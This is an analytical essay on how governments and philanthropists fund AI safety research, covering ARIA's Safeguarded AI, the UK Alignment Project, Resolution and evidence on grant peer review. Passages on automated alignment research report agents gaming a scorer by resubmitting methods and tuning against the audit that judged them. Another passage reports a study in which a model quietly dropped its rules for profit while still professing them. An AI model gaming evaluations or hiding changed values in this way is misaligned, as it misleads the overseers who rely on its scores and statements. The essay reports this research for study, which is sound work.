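The rest of the budget is harder to follow. In autumn 2026, ARIA's *Insights* page announced £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Adding the £14.2 million for the original tools, the £18 million that Ammann moved and the £6.4 million for the preparatory phases gives £60.6 million, which exceeds the £59 million total even before counting theory grants. Either some of these sums overlap, some awards were smaller than the amounts on offer, or ARIA has raised the total without updating the stated figure.

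Most of the mathematical work continued. In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. The closed projects had not necessarily failed, because ARIA had always planned to review the theory work before a second phase. The researchers are supposed to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI would write world models, specifications and proofs. The 2025 timetable called for a full version in September 2026 and working software about a year later.

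The applications teams have produced mainly groundwork. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled the chains mathematically and identified promising uses for the technology. This work would help in building a gatekeeper for drug deliveries, but it doesn't test one. None of ARIA's public updates describes a gatekeeper in real use. The original deadline for putting one into use was the end of 2027, when the whole programme is due to finish.

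### A well-timed stop, or an easier goal?

The halt of the machine-learning award looks like a good example of staged funding. ARIA had budgeted £1 million to prepare for a decision on whether to spend £18 million, and it stopped when the reason for spending the larger sum weakened. Dalrymple was also cancelling a central part of his own plan, which many officials would find embarrassing. Stopping would have been much harder for a funder that had already hired staff and opened a laboratory.

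Stopping the competition so close to the deadline wasted most of the applicants' work and may discourage good teams from applying next time. A full proposal could run to 50 pages and needed promises of outside money, and the competition was open to teams that had received nothing from the first phase. ARIA could have spent a few weeks reading the proposals, which would have shown whether the applicants agreed with Dalrymple about what general AI would soon do. Since he already expected to reject them all, the information might not have been worth much, but getting it would have taken little effort.

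A less flattering reading is that ARIA replaced a hard safety goal with an easier one. In 2024, Dalrymple wrote that success in all three areas would reveal "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". Two years later, the programme's main demonstration is secure software, which DARPA's HACMS programme had shown to be possible a decade earlier. Dalrymple proposed the verified firewall before Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, so her appointment does not seem to explain the change.

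HACMS proved that small, carefully chosen components were secure, but the amount of work rose steeply with the size of the software. ARIA's new goal is to find out whether AI can make such proofs practical for much larger systems. According to the latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, teams will work in eight-week cycles while a separate group tries to break what they build, so ARIA should find out fairly quickly whether the method works.

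But this is a different kind of safety, because a verified firewall that can keep attackers out of a power station can't stop an AI that legitimately runs the station from making a disastrous decision. Ammann is open about the shift towards resilience, which was also one of Dalrymple's aims in his original thesis. Still, the government has less reason than it did in 2024 to expect that this programme will show how to control a very powerful AI.

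I think the decision to cancel the £18 million was well supported, but the decision to drop the second phase of applications was less well supported.

The spread of powerful AI and the lack of an international agreement make it less likely that a power-grid demonstration would change how the world uses AI. But a safer power grid would be just as useful, and a trial on a grid would have tested the world model much more severely than secure software will. Dalrymple himself had written that success in any one of the three areas would make the programme valuable.

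ARIA's best defence is that the programme had two years left, which made starting with software reasonable. Dalrymple argued that results come faster in information technology than in physical industries, and that AI is already making cyberattacks easier. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications, and has left open whether to invite more proposals in 2027. But the programme ends that year, so another funder would probably have to pay for a serious trial on a power grid.

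The concern that ended the machine-learning award also applies to the new work. If AI companies will soon be able to verify a firewall without help, ARIA's £22 million may add little. Dalrymple even hoped the companies would use ARIA's free tools to train better models. The case for public money is stronger where the software's owner can't pay for verification, or where a company would keep the proof to itself. Verifying a water utility's firewall is a better use of the money than building another general proof-writing system.

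### When research may be overtaken

ARIA's decision raises a problem for any slow programme in a fast-moving field. If public research produces something companies would have built later, its only benefit is that the result arrives sooner.

Suppose the £18 million award could have produced a capability worth £20 million a year to the public by the end of 2027. If companies would otherwise have produced it at the end of 2031, success would have given the public four extra years of use, worth £80 million, and the award would have needed a 22.5% chance of success to break even. If companies would have produced it by the middle of 2028, success would have given the public six extra months, worth £10 million, so the award would have cost more than it was worth even if success had been certain.

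A short lead can still be valuable if a disaster is likely during it. An official who always waits for better AI will never fund anything, since next year's AI will be better too. AI can speed up only some steps of the research. It may write a model of a power grid in a day, but finding out how often the real grid departs from that model over five years takes five years, so a government that expects to need the answer in 2031 has to start now.

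AI has begun to speed up some alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults to fix in small, openly available models. The faults included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip.

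A separate program scored every method on three to five public tests, without showing the agents the questions. It combined the scores so that a method got zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. The rules prohibited copying answers from a stronger model and disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten faults, the agents' leading method also improved the model on an extra test they hadn't known about. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

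Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault and kept the best, which partly rewards luck. The agents still cost much less per hour, not counting the chips. Five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, or about $4 an hour each, while one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

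In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent had used the same audit to improve its work, so the early version's score is probably inflated.

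A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating among the agents' 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to hide their cheating, and agents that tried harder might escape detection.

The larger limitation is that the agents had good tests. Nobody has a test for a fault that hasn't appeared yet, and some faults may show up only after an AI has worked for days, which makes each trial slow. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about research that people can't easily check. Even if the AIs doing this research aren't trying to sabotage it, they may argue convincingly that a new model is safe but make a serious mistake that neither people nor other AIs notice. Developers would then release the model with false confidence.

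A funder can use this distinction to decide what to pay for. Training a controller to perform well in a simulated power grid gives a score within minutes, so AI agents may soon do much of that work cheaply. There is no such score for noticing that the simulation has left out wildfires. Public money is more likely to add something if it pays for new tests, checks of world models against real equipment, and long experiments that agents can't shorten.

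The same reasoning applies to LawZero. Once it has a working method for rewriting its training data, AI agents could probably run many small experiments within a few weeks to compare the rewritten data with ordinary data.

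## The Alignment Project: many small grants

ARIA and LawZero each planned a large programme around one design. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most powerful AI models before their release, has instead spread its money over dozens of separate ideas through the Alignment Project. The fund had just over £15 million when it launched in July 2025, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 it had £27 million for 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each.

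Suppose each of the 60 projects has a 3% chance of producing an important new idea. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 84%. But they could all fail together if they relied on the same view of how future AI will work, which is a good reason to fund economists and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists.

### From 800 applications to 60 awards

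Applicants began with an expression of interest. They had 500 words to describe the problem and their solution, another 500 for what they would deliver and when, and 200 for the budget. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the deadline was 10 September 2025 and applicants would hear back a week later. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. If the institute kept to its timetable, its staff had about five working days to read them all.

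They shortlisted 101 teams, each of which then spent three or four weeks with a "research sponsor", an institute researcher who helped them improve the method, the budget and the plan for dealing with risks. Sponsors took no part in the final assessment, to avoid what the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) calls "advocacy bias". Expert reviewers and a board assessed the full proposals, and each of the fund's backers could also score them by its own criteria. Sixty teams won grants, which was 59% of those shortlisted and less than 8% of all applicants.

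About 700 teams failed at the first stage, and the institute gave them no individual feedback. If each expression of interest took three days, those teams spent nearly ten working years in total on theirs.

The institute generally pays winners monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. If a team can't finish, its funders can end the grant or ask for some of the money back. These terms limit the loss from a failing project, but a small non-profit without savings may struggle to pay salaries before the money arrives.

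Applicants had to satisfy all five criteria in the table. The last column compares them with the four questions about a credible path.

| Criterion | What the institute looked for | Closest question about a credible path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that matters for alignment | None |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes, with a realistic budget and timetable | Does the team know the steps? |
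| Innovation | More than a small improvement on existing work | None |
| Actionability | Concrete results and a plan for getting them to people who could use them | Would anyone adopt it? |
| Team | Relevant expertise, a good record and a reasonable budget | Does the team know the steps? |

A team could meet the feasibility criterion by showing that it could finish its research. It didn't have to show that the research would lead to a safe AI, or that such an AI would arrive in time. The institute also told applicants that it had no preference between immediate and longer-term benefits.

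That standard is sensible for a small grant but would be a poor one for a large award. LawZero won one of the 60 grants for early work on Scientist AI. Reviewers could reasonably approve that work without deciding whether the finished system was worth C$300 million, so the grant is only weak evidence that the larger award is justified.

### When is a theory feasible?

Many of the funded projects are theoretical, so their teams can't build a small prototype first. For example, Ben Van Roy will develop a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned AI, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. A good mathematician will almost certainly produce some model, so the project is feasible in the institute's sense. The larger risk is that the model leaves out whatever makes real AI dangerous.

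*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), which the institute helped fund, probably comes from this project. Earlier theorists usually compared an AI's performance with the best possible result, and sometimes with the worst. But an AI that earns a company £90 million when it could have earned £100 million hasn't caused a catastrophe. The paper adds a baseline that separates harm from disappointing performance, and another reference value meant to reflect alignment researchers' fears better than the worst case does. No experiment could have shown in advance that the team would find useful definitions. Reviewers could judge only whether the old definitions were inadequate and whether the team was likely to improve on them.

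Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's project is easier to test. They study optimisers, the programs that adjust a model during training. An ordinary optimiser is a little like a ball that rolls downhill and settles in a valley, and it is hard to predict which valley. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca designed one that keeps moving, more like a ball without friction. The time it spends in each place should follow a known probability distribution, so researchers might be able to predict what sort of model they will get.

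De Luca and Silverstein published the method in 2022, so reviewers could judge published work as well as the proposal. A related paper, *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026), appeared a month before the institute announced the award. The new project will test whether the optimiser works on larger models, and a grant of this size may well be enough to find out. It will also test whether researchers can use the optimiser to steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions" and away from simpler, misaligned ones. This second aim depends on aligned models being the more complex ones, and if they aren't, the optimiser could work as designed and still do little for safety.

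A third project concerns failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million answers, a tester needs about three million answers without a failure. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta will apply statistical tools that other fields already use for rare events. Their use elsewhere makes the project look very feasible, but any estimate based on common failures may miss a rare one with a different cause.

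Jiang's grant is also a small example of staged funding. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, is giving four projects C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. Its C$1 million would cover only two extensions at the full rate, so it will have to choose among the projects or find more money.

### Early results

The grants can last up to two years, so it is too soon to judge the fund by its results. One of the more useful papers so far, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), has largely negative findings. The Alignment Project and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving both funded the work. The paper tests a prominent method for making models behave well in situations that their training examples don't cover. With this method, developers first train the model on many documents about the principles it should follow, and only later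 show it examples of good behaviour.

In the main experiment, a model chose which of five ships to send on a trading run. It could follow a charter of rules or pick the most profitable option. Baines and colleagues trained it on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of text about the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the rules and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that put profit first, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. But it endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

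The documents also did little to teach rules that the later examples left out. In another experiment, the examples covered five of the charter's seven rules. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the documents.

Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may use the method differently. Their largest model had 110 billion parameters, so a frontier model might also behave differently. Still, this is a good use of a small grant. A company has little commercial reason to publish evidence that a popular safety method is fragile, and other researchers can now check whether the problem appears in their own models.

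The institute will review a final report from each team to see whether the team delivered what it had agreed to. This is a fair way to hold a team to its contract, but a team can deliver every promised paper without making any AI safer. The institute would learn more by checking a few years later whether anyone had used the results.

### The second round

The UK government's February 2026 announcement of the 60 awards, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, said that a second round was due to open that summer. In March, the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gave the same date. But by August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* said that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

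The institute gave no reason there, but it had lost some of the people who ran the fund. In June, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and other members of its alignment team left to start a new organisation, now called Resolution, with researchers from the non-profit Timaeus. Their departure may have contributed to the decision.

A general shortage of money seems a less likely explanation. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that in October the government promised the institute another £120 million, more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), the money is for research, technical standards and testing AI systems. That could include new alignment grants, but the published breakdown doesn't mention any.

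### Would the research have happened anyway?

For its earlier Challenge Fund, which offered grants of up to £200,000, the AI Security Institute asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (*Grants*). The Alignment Project's five criteria include no such test, although applicants had to explain why they needed the money and declare any other funding.

If half of the 60 projects would have gone ahead without the fund, it caused only 30, at £900,000 each.

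Companies and philanthropists provided part of the £27 million, but the announcements don't say how much came from the British government. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and enough for 12 average grants. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would increase the number of projects the fund could support without influencing how the institute chose them. If so, the institute's reviewing attracted private money to outside researchers, which counts in favour of the public scheme. But OpenAI might have given the same sum to other safety research, in which case the fund only changed who received it.

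The institute could get better evidence by surveying the 41 teams that reached the final stage and lost. If most of those that nearly won found money elsewhere and did the same research, the fund probably added little, but if most dropped the research, it probably added a lot. A short survey would cost almost nothing compared with another round of grants.

### Is public money still needed?

In July 2026, a month after its launch, Resolution announced a grant of up to US$160 million (about £120 million) from Coefficient Giving, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

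Resolution plans to combine theory with experiments and to automate much of the work. It acknowledges that all of its research bets could fail, so by funding it, Coefficient Giving has taken the kind of risk that supporters of public funding expect private donors to avoid. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says that US$108 million is certain and that the other US$52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing it needs, not on research results.

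This grant is the best evidence that public money is becoming unnecessary. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, while the Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to its awards. Resolution also expects far more philanthropy from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who make money when Anthropic goes public. It says a shortage of experienced researchers is one of the main obstacles to spending the money already available. If so, another public fund may mainly raise those researchers' salaries.

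One reply is that safety researchers should not depend on people whose wealth depends on AI companies. If a team found that nobody could safely build the next generation of models, and companies acted on the finding, the donors' shares could fall sharply in value. Resolution chose to stay outside the companies partly because, in its words, "We might need to yell", but the new wealth it hopes for comes largely from those companies.

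This is a good argument for public money, but a weaker one for the Alignment Project as it stands, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon back the fund and the rules let each backer apply its own criteria. A public list showing who paid for each grant would let outsiders check whether companies had avoided projects that might embarrass them. The government also has ties to these companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in computing, model credits and other support for the government's new biosecurity laboratory. Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, now leads international affairs at Anthropic (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*).

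Supporters of public funding also say it is more stable. In principle a government can support a field for decades, whereas Resolution began with a single donor. But the Alignment Project is a poor example of stability, because Britain announced a second round in February and had postponed it by August.

The most convincing reply is that the Alignment Project can support university research, including by paying the salaries of postdoctoral researchers and PhD students. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of training. It admits that it may compete with other groups for scarce senior researchers and reduce opportunities for younger ones. It will pass some of its grant on to outside researchers but calls that budget small. The Alignment Project has also brought in specialists from other subjects. One of its grants pays five researchers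 at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen to work full time for two years on whether AI models can detect when they are being tested (ELLIS Institute, 2026).

The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris won another grant to study how rules and incentives could make AI safer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites a paper they have since written on the subject with Andrew Koh. A large alignment institute might never have hired them, and they probably would not have wanted to leave Yale and MIT to join one.

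Public money therefore still seems useful for training new researchers, attracting people from other fields and testing the methods that companies rely on. Governments have less reason to fund a second Resolution, which would compete for the same senior staff. The public fund has already lost some of its people to philanthropy, which is nearly the reverse of the usual worry that government spending will crowd out private spending.

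### A small pool of experts

The same people often advise, apply and lead in this field. The AI Security Institute lists seven expert advisers who guide the Alignment Project. One is Yoshua Bengio, whose organisation won a grant. Another, Buck Shlegeris, runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, and a third, Sydney Levine, is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, spoke at the launch for ARIA, one of the fund's backers. Irving helped launch the fund and now leads Resolution, which may compete with its grant holders for staff. One of his colleagues there co-wrote the paper on alignment midtraining.

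None of this shows that anyone acted improperly. The advisers have no vote, according to the institute's published account of the selection process, and nothing suggests that Bengio helped choose LawZero. Under the rules, the institute considers conflicts of interest from the first stage and keeps sponsors off the final panel.

But the sponsors also assessed the expressions of interest and eliminated seven out of eight applicants at that stage, so any good ideas from those applicants never reached the separate panel. The institute's own interests had also shaped the competition before anyone applied. It acknowledged that it had described some of its research priorities in more detail than others largely because its staff and their collaborators had worked on them. An applicant with a very different idea could still apply, but had less guidance on how to make it fit.

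The conflict rules also deal more with choosing grants than with what happens afterwards. Sponsors normally hold monthly calls with the teams they support, so some teams may have needed a new sponsor when members of the alignment team left only months after the awards. Requiring sponsors to hand over their projects before leaving would reduce the disruption without preventing anyone from changing jobs.

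Excluding everyone with a connection to an applicant would remove many of the people who understand the proposals. A more practical rule would be to publish the reviewers' names after each round, along with the decisions each one stayed out of. The institute could also let mathematicians and economists with no stake in AI safety read a random sample of rejected applications. They would be less likely to favour a colleague, but might find it harder to tell whether a good theorem would matter for a real AI.

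## Can reviewers pick the proposals that will succeed?

The Alignment Project's reviewers and the governments that backed LawZero had to guess which research would work before anyone had done it. A rule that governments should fund only credible proposals assumes that reviewers can guess well. Researchers have tested that assumption for decades in medicine and recently in AI safety, and the results give reason to be wary of trying to pick a single winner.

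### A test on AI safety proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers judge 135 short research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote the proposals in answer to 45 questions, most based on real projects pitched to Anthropic's research fellows. The judges had six months to four years of experience. Four judges independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

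Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each judge's preferences with those of the pair the judge had not talked to. Before any discussion, judges agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

To get a usable test for AI models, the team kept only the clearest cases, in which one judge was strongly confident after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. On the resulting 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals, the other judges preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another judge had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%. But a funder can't discard the comparisons its reviewers find difficult, so 77% probably overstates how often two reviewers would agree on a real shortlist.

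Discussion didn't help much by itself. Across all confidence levels, agreement with the other pair was 53% before the discussions and 49% after. It rose only among strongly confident judges, from 59% to 68%, and each of those figures comes from fewer than 80 comparisons.

Recordings of the discussions suggest why judges disagreed. In 28% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal, the text was confusing, or it was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question. In another 9%, one judge didn't know about earlier research. More time might have resolved many of these disagreements. The judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, according to a calculation by a reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong. More time would help less with the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations about how AI or a technique would behave, or the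 21% where judges gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of making progress.

AI models did worse than people. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60% of the 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points. The others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When two proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to.

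Models also tend to rate proposals too generously. *SoundnessBench* (2026) gave them 327 research proposals that human experts had rated for soundness. With ordinary instructions, the models approved about 65% of the unsound ones. Instructions to be much harsher cut that to about 15%, but a combined score for accuracy on sound and unsound proposals rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, so the models must also have started rejecting many sound proposals. On this evidence, a funder shouldn't let a model make the first cut, even with 800 applications and a week to read them.

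These results don't show whether the experts were right, because nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE. If all ten judges were wrong about which techniques will work on future AI, a model that matched their judgments perfectly would be wrong too. *TastyBench* instead asks models to predict how quickly papers will collect citations. The models did badly at that too, but the paper says citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

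A better test would be to carry out a random sample of proposals, including ones the experts disliked. The real projects behind TASTE were meant to take one or two people four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. At that rate, the computing for all 50 proposals would cost at most $3 million. Salaries would cost extra, but a government would learn whether its experts can pick good AI safety research before trusting them with much larger sums.

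### Do better scores lead to better results?

Medical research has data on how funded grants turned out. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest funder of biomedical research, and its panels give each application a percentile score, where a lower number is better. The largest analysis of these scores covers 137,215 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008. It compares grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, and adjusts for the applicant's institution and earlier papers and grants.

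A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer highly cited papers. The panels had therefore noticed something about the proposals that they couldn't have learned from the applicants' CVs.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) re-analyses 102,740 of the same grants, those with scores of 20 or better, and reaches a much more negative conclusion. Within that group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. According to a January 2025 review, *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, the scores distinguished a more productive grant from a less productive one about 54% of the time. Nearly all of the useful information was in the top 2% of scores. There was almost none between 2% and 20%, and the NIH and other agencies usually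 set their funding cutoff between 10% and 20%.

The two analyses use the same data and don't really contradict each other. The average grant led to 291 citations, but the standard deviation was 574, because a few grants led to a great many citations and many led to few. A 15% difference is about 44 citations, or one-thirteenth of that standard deviation. An advantage that small helps an agency that makes thousands of awards a good deal, but it gives almost nothing to a government choosing between two designs for safe AI, because luck and unforeseen problems will matter far more.

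These results also cover only research that was funded. If a panel rejects a brilliant idea and the applicant gives up, there are no papers to count. The first analysis argued that the NIH was unlikely to be rejecting many high-potential proposals, because better scores went with better results among the grants it funded. This is reasonable for ordinary proposals but less convincing for strange ones, which a panel may reject for reasons that seldom apply to the proposals it accepts.

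Looking only at winners can also make reviewers seem worse than they are. Suppose that scores explained 25% of the differences in results across all applications. If the agency funded the top 20%, and both scores and results followed a bell curve, scores would explain only about 7% of the differences among winners. This effect only partly explains the NIH panels' weak showing. Their scores explained 1% of the differences among winners, which under the same assumptions implies only about 4% across all applications. These figures are rough because citations don't follow a bell curve.

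### When reviewers disagree

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement about which applications were better. An application's result seemed to depend more on who read it than on what it proposed. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports one reason. Each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

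All 25 applications in this experiment had won funding, some of them after revision, so it doesn't prove that peer review is arbitrary, although people have cited it as proof. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that reviewers who disagree about the order of 25 good proposals may still agree about which proposals are bad. They looked at two sets of scores that covered the full range, one for 2,076 NIH applications and the other for 72 applications to a smaller biomedical programme. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement between reviewers was above 0.6 in both sets. When Erosheva and colleagues kept only the top proposals, estimates of zero became quite likely.

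That explanation is incomplete. In a larger experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which the agency had rejected, and agreement was still low.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal was good enough to fund for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top ones. Greater expertise made almost no difference.

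Agreement within a panel can hide how much reviewers disagree. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement before and after panels met. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The members of each panel had persuaded one another, and a different panel would have settled on different proposals. A minister who hears that a panel was nearly unanimous should ask whether a second panel has reviewed the same applications.

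The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging about ordinary review. It analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found moderate reliability, between 0.50 and 0.65 once the scores for each application were averaged. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from lasting differences between reviewers, so replacing or retraining those who disagree most often would do little to reduce it. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found good agreement on 24,897 applications for European research funding. Reviewers' scores were typically within about five points of the application's average on a 100-point scale, although five points can decide the outcome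 for a proposal near the cut-off.

Adding reviewers makes scores more reliable. If r is the reliability of one reviewer, the reliability of the average of n reviewers is:

n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

At the Austrian Science Fund, r was 0.26. Averaging the scores of three reviewers would raise reliability to 0.51, and averaging nine would raise it to 0.76, just above the level researchers usually call good. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ from one reviewer to the next. If nine experts all distrust an unfamiliar idea for the same mistaken reason, their average score will be very reliable but too low.

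These findings suggest that reviewers can remove weak proposals and may recognise a few outstanding ones, but can't reliably rank the wide range in between. If that holds for AI safety, the Alignment Project's reviewers could probably reject the worst few hundred applications safely, but choosing 60 winners from a shortlist of 101 would have involved a lot of luck, even though every shortlisted team had to meet the same five criteria.

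### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

A new design for safe AI is more unusual than most grant proposals, so it matters whether reviewers treat novelty fairly. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in a real competition at an American medical school. There were 150 proposals on hormone-related diseases, and 142 researchers each scored 15 randomly assigned ones from 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

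Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by having a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords, then counting how many pairs of those keywords had never appeared together in about 21 million earlier articles. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth scored badly. After adjusting for the topic, the applicant's record and the way the proposal was written, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel.

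This is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. The experiment randomised who read each proposal but couldn't randomise how novel each proposal was. The 2.7-point estimate uses only 689 of the scores, and without the adjustments the gap shrinks to 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. Very novel proposals may also deserve lower scores because more of them fail. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out.

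The study's other main finding, that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own research, is more secure because it does rest on the random assignment. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones. If only the closest experts had judged each proposal, its rank would have moved by almost 32 positions on average.

When experts couldn't see the names, they were harsher on work like their own, probably because they could see more of its flaws. Hiding names might therefore remove some favouritism in AI safety too, where the worry is that a small circle of experts will favour one another. It wouldn't help with a proposal like Scientist AI, because any reviewer in the field would recognise its author at once.

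### Three other ways to choose

If reviewers can't rank the good proposals, a funder could choose among them by lottery. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* reports that Pier's team suggested a partial lottery, in which reviewers would first remove the weaker proposals. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some small exploratory grants this way since 2013. The NIH's scores were informative at the very top, so it would make sense to fund the few outstanding proposals outright and use the lottery only for those just below them.

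Where scores contain almost no information, a lottery does about as well as a panel and saves reviewers from arguing over tiny differences, though it won't find better research than a good panel would. It can also help supply the missing evidence about rejected proposals. Suppose the AI Security Institute had funded its 20 strongest finalists and drawn lots for the other 40 grants among the remaining 81. The 40 winners and 41 losers would then have differed only by luck. By following both groups for a few years, the institute could have measured what its money achieved and how many of the losers did the research anyway.

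The weakness of a lottery is that reviewers screen proposals before the draw. If they mark down the most novel ideas, those ideas may never reach it.

Another option is to fund proposals that divide reviewers, though the direct evidence doesn't support it. A proposal scored 9, 9 and 2 has a lower average than one scored 7, 7 and 7, but it may be the one with a chance of doing something important. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* finds no link between the spread of reviewers' scores and later citations in 227 biomedical grants. The test is limited because all 227 had won funding on their average scores, in a competition that rejected 89% of applicants. A proposal that one reviewer loved and the others hated would rarely have been funded.

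Many disagreements in the TASTE discussions came from misreading or from not knowing about earlier research, and nobody should fund a proposal because a reviewer misunderstood it. Reviewers could therefore talk first, and the funder could then look for proposals where they still expected different experimental results. A small grant could pay for an experiment to settle the disagreement. This would suit LawZero's method of rewriting training data, because comparing two small models could show which side was right.

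A funder can also let one person approve a proposal. ARPA-E, the American energy research agency, gives its programme directors this discretion. The NIH data contain a little evidence in favour. About 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than 50, and officials made exceptions to fund them when they would normally have been rejected. These grants earned more citations than their scores predicted. However, the officials rarely made such exceptions, and they might have chosen less well if they had made many more.

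The choice of rule matters a lot for unusual ideas. Suppose three reviewers decide independently, and each has a 30% chance of backing a good but unusual proposal and a 10% chance of backing a bad one.

| Rule | Chance of funding the good proposal | Chance of funding the bad one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three must agree | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Two must agree | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Any one can approve it | 65.7% | 27.1% |

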